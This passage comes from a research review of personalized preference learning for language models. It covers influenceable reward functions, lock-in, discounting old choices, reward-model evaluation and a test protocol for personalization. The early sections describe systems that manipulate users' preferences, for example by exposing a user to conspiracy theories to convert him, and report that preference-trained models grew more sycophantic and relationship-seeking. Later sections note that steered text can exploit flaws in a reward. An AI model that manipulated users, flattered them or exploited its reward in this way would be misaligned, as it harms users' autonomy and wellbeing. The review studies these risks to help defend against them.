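A personalized system can also influence the preferences it is meant to follow. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the system does. An action can then be good by the person's current preferences but bad by their earlier ones.

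In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want and would score at −100. But the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction over a long enough period will convert him.

Relying on Bob's original preferences avoids that result but can cause what Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will act to keep him one. Retraining the system regularly may not help, because Bob will keep saying he likes the material.

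Planning over a shorter period removes some, but not all, incentives to influence people. Clickbait, for example, gets an immediate response even though it reduces the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what the system should aim for when preferences change. All eight either reward some undesirable influence or are so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. One of the cautious definitions allows influence only if every version of the person, before and after the change, would prefer the outcome to having no system.

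Most of the decoding methods covered so far score only the current answer, so they aren't directly rewarded for changing a user's preferences over several conversations. They can still lock in old preferences by limiting what the user sees. Suppose a user's weights favor brevity and little warmth, so every answer is brief and matter-of-fact. If the user later wants more sympathy, their choice between two equally cold answers can't reveal it. The old weights will appear stable because nothing tests them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticizes personalization for treating today's inferred preferences as a fixed target.

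The answers people choose may also have side effects. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues found that models trained on people's preferences were more popular but also more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The differences were about half a point on a ten-point scale. Kirk and colleagues warn that these traits could harm users in the long term.

Recent experiments show that using AI can change attitudes, although they didn't measure preference weights or test personalized systems. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had originally asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study with 981 people, daily conversations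 moved preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

To test personalization, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots for five days of conversations about relationships. One chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, one had a profile based on a survey, and one had no personal information. Participants came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more useful and competent, but these changes were about the same in all three groups.

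People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations revealed more about themselves as the days went on, compared with people whose chatbot had no personal information. However, both personalized groups ended the study less convinced than the group without personalization that it is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a trial with 20 sessions, also varied whether the AI had access to earlier chats. According to Akbulut and colleagues, access had no effect on how appealing people found the AI or on their social and emotional health, but it made them more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool.

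There is good evidence that repeated use changes how people feel about AI, but the evidence that personalization adds to this effect is weaker and mixed. Researchers could test whether personalization changes preference weights by randomly giving users either personalized answers or the shared model's answers. Both groups would judge the same pairs of answers before and after several weeks. Noise and the general effect of using a chatbot should be similar in both groups, so any extra change in the personalized group would be due to personalization.

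### Remedies and their costs

A developer can respond to a change of mind by gradually discounting old choices. In the logistic regression, this means multiplying each choice's log-probability by a factor that shrinks with age:

factor = 0.5^(number of choices since ÷ half-life)

Suppose a user picks the shorter answer in 40 of 50 comparisons, with those 40 spread evenly through the 50, and then picks the longer answer ten times in a row. If every choice counts equally, the shorter answer still leads by 40 to 20. If each choice's weight has a half-life of ten choices, the weighted totals are about 5.8 for the shorter answer and 8.9 for the longer one, so the estimate now favors the longer answer.

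Discounting also throws away useful data if the user hasn't changed. With a half-life of ten choices, the estimate is never more precise than one from about 29 equally weighted choices, however long the record. Keswani and colleagues note that weighting choices differently is suitable when preferences really change, while noisy answers require a fitting method that tolerates mistakes. A developer can choose the half-life that best predicts users' later choices. If predictions are best without discounting, there is little evidence that preferences have changed.

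Separate weights for each topic account for differences in context but leave less data for estimating each one. A PRISM participant with 20 pairs on five topics would have four per topic. A compromise is to start each topic's weights at the user's overall weights, just as a new user's estimate can start from the average user's. With the same penalty as in the earlier new-user example, one contrary choice lowers a weight from 1 to 0.40, which keeps the overall preference, and five lower it to −0.68, which reverses it for that topic.

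Asking again is the most direct way to detect both noise and change, but it takes up the user's time. Repeating a pair too soon may also test memory more than preference. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a system that asks people to reconsider an answer after a related event in their lives. Someone might, for example, judge advice about a job interview differently after the interview. BITE needs data about the user's behaviour to detect such events, which raises privacy concerns, and it can't tell whether the user acted on the answer. Judgments made in hindsight also don't solve the problem of influence, because a system rewarded for them could do well by changing the person's standards, as Carroll and colleagues point out.

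To avoid lock-in, the system could occasionally show answers that the current weights don't favour. If a user who was inferred to prefer short answers starts choosing longer ones, the system can update its estimate. Some of these test answers will suit the user less well, so the developer has to decide how often to show them. Limiting the guidance strength also helps, since it leaves more variety in ordinary answers.

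Showing users their weights would let them correct mistakes without making more comparisons, but only if the dimensions have meaningful names. Even then, the names may not cover what matters. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that length, formatting and refusal language, which its survey of priorities didn't ask about, were at least as closely related to people's ratings as text-based measures of the qualities it did ask about. Sliders for "creativity" and "factuality" could look right to a user even though the system was wrong about formatting. It might be better to show the user two answers to a familiar question, one written with the current weights and one with the proposed change, and let them choose.

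## Testing whether the user gets better answers

A set of weights can predict a user's choices well and still produce answers the user doesn't prefer. Researchers use four kinds of test, listed here from the least direct to the most direct:

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out choices | Whether the user's reward ranks two existing answers as the user did | Whether the reward can guide new text |
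| Scores from a reward model | Whether steering raised a score | Flaws in the reward that the steered text exploits |
| Verdicts of a language model playing the user | Whether a simulated user prefers the new answers | Differences between the simulation and the person |
| Judgments by the users themselves | Whether the person prefers the new answers | Mistakes the person doesn't notice, and improvements that would please anyone |

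Scoring the steered text is a more direct test than predicting a user's held-out choices, but unlike that test, it can be circular. If the same reward is used to steer the text and to score it, a high score mostly shows that the steering worked as designed. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) used various rewards to steer frozen models that were writing titles for researchers' papers, then scored the titles with the same reward that had steered them. With the smallest model, one shared reward scored the steered title above the unsteered one 98% of the time. But the steered titles had less wording in common with the researchers' real titles, with an overlap score of 31 compared with 40 for the unsteered titles.

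### Accuracy on held-out choices

Lee and colleagues compared VRF with a shared reward model and earlier methods on the same data. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices each method predicted, averaged over users in the training data and new users:

| | Simulated users with very diverse tastes | People choosing between summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
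| VPL | 86.6 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 89.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

VRF beats the shared model by about five percentage points on the simulated users but by only 1.7 on PRISM, or one extra correct prediction in about 59 choices. VPL and LoRe don't beat the shared model on PRISM. People's inconsistent answers limit how accurate any method can be, but that limit is probably higher than 62%.

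Some of VRF's lead may come from its training method rather than from what it learns about each user. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty, its accuracy on PRISM falls to 58.2%, below the shared model's. Replacing each user's weights with another user's would show how much the weights contribute.

Rezk and colleagues made a similar comparison with 139 new PRISM users. The shared model predicted 64.5% of their choices, PReF 62.7%, PAL 62.5%, VPL 60.3% and LoRe 56.5%. Personalization did help on a dataset of summaries, where users had simple style preferences and each new user had made 100 choices. PAL predicted 87.0% of choices there and LoRe 82.6%, compared with 73.7% for the shared model. Lee and colleagues found much lower accuracy for the same methods on summaries, so this result needs confirmation.

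### Why PReF's gains on PRISM were larger

Shenfeld and colleagues reported much larger gains than those above on their version of PRISM. With fewer than ten choices from each new user, PReF's predictions scored 10 to 15 points higher than a shared reward model's on AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 50. The gains were probably larger for several reasons, all related to the synthetic judgments.

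GPT-4o made the choices under instructions to ignore which answer was better in general and consider only the user in the profile. This removes much of the agreement between users that makes a shared reward accurate. The answers in each pair also differed in ways that matter to individuals, because Shenfeld and colleagues kept only controversial prompts and used answers rewritten for particular participants. In the original PRISM data, two models simply answered the same question, and their answers may not have differed on anything the participant cared about.

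The synthetic choices were probably less noisy, too, because GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders and the two verdicts were averaged. PReF also had the overlap between users that the real data lack. New users' choices came from prompts the reward model had already seen in training, although the final test used new prompts.

No experiment separates these causes. In a useful experiment, real people would judge PReF's rewritten pairs. The main problem would be the original PRISM pairs if PReF still had a large lead, and the simulated participants if the lead disappeared.

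### Does accuracy predict the quality of the text?

Researchers had doubts about reward accuracy before they applied them to personalization. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same kind of data, with a different share of the labels reversed for each. Each model took a turn as the true reward while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes. The measure of success was how much of the possible improvement a substitute achieved:

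share achieved = improvement in true reward when the substitute selects ÷ improvement when the true reward selects

If selecting with the true reward raises the average from 2 to 4 and selecting with a substitute raises it from 2 to 3, the substitute's share of the true reward's gain is 0.5. With best-of-N, this share had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the substitute's accuracy, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But substitutes with similar accuracy sometimes had quite different shares.

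The correlation also depended on the kind of prompt. For mathematics prompts, it was 0.61 when Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics and 0.29 when they measured accuracy on ordinary chat. A developer should therefore test a reward on the kinds of questions users ask.

Rezk and colleagues found a weaker link for personalized rewards. They measured how often the full steering score, which adds the frozen model's log-probability to the weighted reward, ranked the user's chosen answer first. This score can rank the chosen answer below another even when the reward alone ranks it first. Suppose the user chose answer A, and the reward is 1 higher for A, but the frozen model's log-probability is 5 higher for answer B. At a guidance strength of 1, the steering score ranks B first.

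Across methods, the rank correlation between the reward's accuracy and the steering score's accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31 on the summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. These figures are imprecise because each is based on only about eight methods. Answer length may also distort them, because the steering score sums log-probabilities over the whole answer, which penalizes longer answers, while the baseline without a reward averages them per token.

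The title-writing task tested the generated text itself. The table shows results for a frozen model with 7 billion parameters, where overlap with the real title is out of 100:

| | Accuracy of the reward | Overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | | 45.5 |
| Shared reward | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| Eight random past choices in the prompt | | 47.4 |
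| Eight relevant past choices in the prompt | | 48.9 |

Rewards whose accuracy differed by more than 30 points led to almost the same overlap. Putting past choices in the prompt worked better than any reward for the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but not for the one with half a billion.

However, accuracy in this task has little to do with personal taste. The rejected title in each pair came from a different paper on a similar subject, so a reward could score well by matching titles to abstracts. The near-identical overlap scores suggest that several of the rewards hardly changed the text. Relevant past choices may help partly because a researcher's papers on one subject share vocabulary.

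The decoder could also be the cause. Most of these reward models were trained on finished answers, and Rashid and colleagues had already shown that such rewards can be arbitrary on unfinished text. But GenARM, whose reward scores individual tokens, did no better, with an overlap of 45.2. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports a similar failure without personalization. Controlled Decoding didn't meaningfully improve an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with any reward model or guidance strength tested. The paper attributes this to the value function, which predicted the final reward poorly.

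These results are good evidence that a developer needs to consider more than accuracy when choosing a reward for steering. They are weaker evidence that personal rewards don't work, since a better decoder might make more use of them.

### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test meant to separate personal fit from general quality. It has 2,830 questions on arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and each with a rubric listing the points that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it. Five annotators then scored how well both answers followed the rubric, from 1 to 5. Answers written to follow it averaged 4.8 to 4.9, and those written to avoid it averaged about 1.5.

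The best reward model was Gemini 3 Flash, which picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. When it was also given the rubric, it was right 98% to 99% of the time.

The models in the main test received no information about the user, so the lower figure measures how often the answer that suits a particular person also looks better in general, not how well the models personalize. Giving the models the user's past questions lowered their accuracy. Training another model to predict the rubric from those questions recovered the loss and often improved on the original score.

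The answers that followed the rubric also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher for helpfulness, so general quality wasn't quite equal. A simple classifier given only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" picked the right answer up to 65% of the time, close to the accuracy of many of the reward models. But paraphrasing all the answers changed the reward models' accuracy by at most about two points, so the models don't seem to rely on superficial style.

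The benchmark's paper tests whether reward models with higher benchmark accuracy also select better answers. Six reward models each picked the best of 16 answers from a small frozen model, and a larger language model checked the selected answers against the rubrics. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the selected answers was 0.26. For each of two older sets of personalized comparisons, from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, it was 0.09.

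Six reward models are far too few to support the paper's claim that the benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer. One reward model came first on both measures, but the least accurate of the six, right only 54% of the time, came second at selecting answers.

### How much of the possible gain a reward captures

Three of the benchmark's creators took a different approach in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. As described earlier, an idealized selector that could see a reference text found much better answers among a frozen model's samples than general reward models did. Ma and colleagues expressed the difference as a share of the possible gain:

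share captured = (score of the reward's pick − score of a single sample) ÷ (score of the ideal pick − score of a single sample)

If a single sample scores 0.20 for overlap with the reference, the best available sample scores 0.30, and the reward model's pick scores 0.22, the reward model captures 20% of the possible gain. With 64 samples to choose from, the best of four general reward models captured 23% on one dataset and less than 12% on the other eight. On the three datasets with long answers, its picks were no better than a single sample.

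No selector can capture the whole gain without seeing the reference, but a trained one can do much better than a general reward model. Ma and colleagues trained a network with 30 million parameters to predict an answer's overlap with the reference from the frozen model's internal representations of the question, the user's profile and the answer. It captured between 12% and 66% of the gain, depending on the dataset. A version with 2.8 million parameters also beat the general reward models on a second measure of overlap that it hadn't been trained on.

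It's less clear whether the network learned individual tastes. On three datasets of product and restaurant recommendations, Ma and colleagues replaced each user's fitted parameters or past examples with another user's. The overlap score changed by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, including VPL, PAL, PReF, LoRe and their own. They suggest that the frozen model had already personalized the candidates, because its prompt included the user's profile, so the selector only had to identify a good match. On this evidence, the selectors' advantage came from training on the task rather than from weights fitted to each user.

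The same network could also steer the frozen model as it generated text. Steering usually worked about as well as picking the best of one to four samples, and much worse than picking the best of 64, so a reward that works well for choosing among samples may still be much less effective for steering.

Overlap with a reference is also only a rough measure of what a user wants. In the three datasets with long answers, a language model had written the reference answers, which came from Personalized RewardBench. The study included no human judgments.

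### What real users preferred

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers. For each of 30 prompts, they saw two answers and picked the better one or neither. PReF used the first 15 choices to estimate each volunteer's weights. In the last 15 comparisons, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a personalized revision of it. The personalized answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

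This is direct evidence that real people preferred the personalized answers, and the volunteers didn't know which comparisons were the test. They were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT, so the result may not apply to other users. Some volunteers almost always preferred the personalized answer, while others were close to indifferent. The paper's chart of individual results covers only 25 people.

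The bigger limitation is that the study doesn't show why the personalized answers won. GPT-4o produced many revisions of its default answer, each with randomly chosen traits, and PReF picked the one with the highest reward for that volunteer. Revising an answer may improve it for everybody, and the reward may favour traits that most people like. The study didn't compare the personalized answers with revisions chosen using a shared reward or another volunteer's weights.

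In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), 34 people compared an assistant's ordinary answers with answers personalized for made-up characters rather than for them. They preferred the personalized answers 62% of the time. The tasks were different from PReF's, so this figure can't be subtracted from PReF's 67%, but it shows that an assistant can reach a win rate above 60% without knowing anything about the user.

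Other studies with people have found small benefits from personalization, though they put personal information in the prompt instead of using preference weights. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators compared generic answers with answers written to fit a list of relevant personal attributes. Personalization helped only marginally, even with recent models, and some open-source models gave worse answers when they had the attributes. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, a profile based on a 26-minute survey likewise made little difference to how useful people found the chatbot.

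UserAlign achieved higher win rates with real people, but its test can't distinguish an answer that suits one person from an answer that most people would like, so the results don't establish that personalization improved the answers.

### A test protocol

A convincing test has to show that the answers improved, that the improvement depends on the user's own weights, and that a simpler method wouldn't have done as well. It should use the following steps:

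1. Set aside users and prompts that played no part in training the rewards. In Lee and colleagues' tests, PReF predicted 94% of choices by simulated users in its training data but only 81% by new ones.
2. Choose the guidance strength on a separate group of users, then keep it fixed.
3. Collect each test user's choices and estimate the weights.
4. Generate answers to new prompts with the user's weights and with each baseline in the table below.
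5. Show the user pairs of answers in random order, without labels, and allow "no preference".
6. Check the same answers for correctness and safety.

| Baseline | What a win over it shows |
|---|---|
| The frozen model with no steering | The whole system improves answers |
| A shared reward with the same decoder | Personal weights add something to general steering |
| The user's preference stated in the prompt | Steering is worth more than asking |
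| The user's past choices placed in the prompt | The rewards make better use of the same data |
| Another user's weights with the same decoder | The improvement depends on whose weights they are |

The test should compare the user's own weights with both the shared reward and another user's weights, because the two comparisons measure different things. If the user likes brief answers and the other user likes long ones, the user's own weights will easily beat the other user's, but a shared reward that mildly favours brevity might do just as well as the user's own weights. The developer should choose the other user at random and rescale that user's weights so that both sets steer the model equally strongly. Otherwise the comparison might only show that one set of weights had a larger effect.

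Kirk and colleagues used a similar design in PRISM-X, though with trained models instead of a frozen one. They compared a base model, a model trained on everyone's choices, a model that also used the participant's own learned preferences, and a model with a personalized prompt. Participants didn't know which model was which. They also stated how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, from nothing to $10, which shows whether a difference is large enough to matter to them.

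The number of users matters more than the number of comparisons per user, because results vary so much between people. If they vary as much as the confidence interval in PReF's study implies, a test would need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%.

An average can also hide people whose answers got worse. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compared answers written with and without a user's profile. Preference for the profile-based answers was 62.8% among expressive users and 38.1% among users who give little feedback. The assistants that shortened their answers most when they had a profile did worst, so length may explain some of the differences between assistants. A developer should therefore report results separately for different groups of users and compare answers of similar length.

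Users can't catch every problem. Someone with a high weight on brevity might prefer an answer about a sore knee that leaves out when to see a doctor. The developer should also test the steered model on questions with known answers and on harmful requests it should refuse, and compare the results with the unsteered model's. The judge for these checks must not be one of the rewards used for steering.

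The checks should cover users with extreme weights as well as typical ones, because a safety failure that affects only the most extreme 1% of users would barely change the average. *One Adapts to Any* points out that a reward learned from one person's limited feedback is more likely to contain errors that the model can exploit, and may exaggerate that person's preferences.
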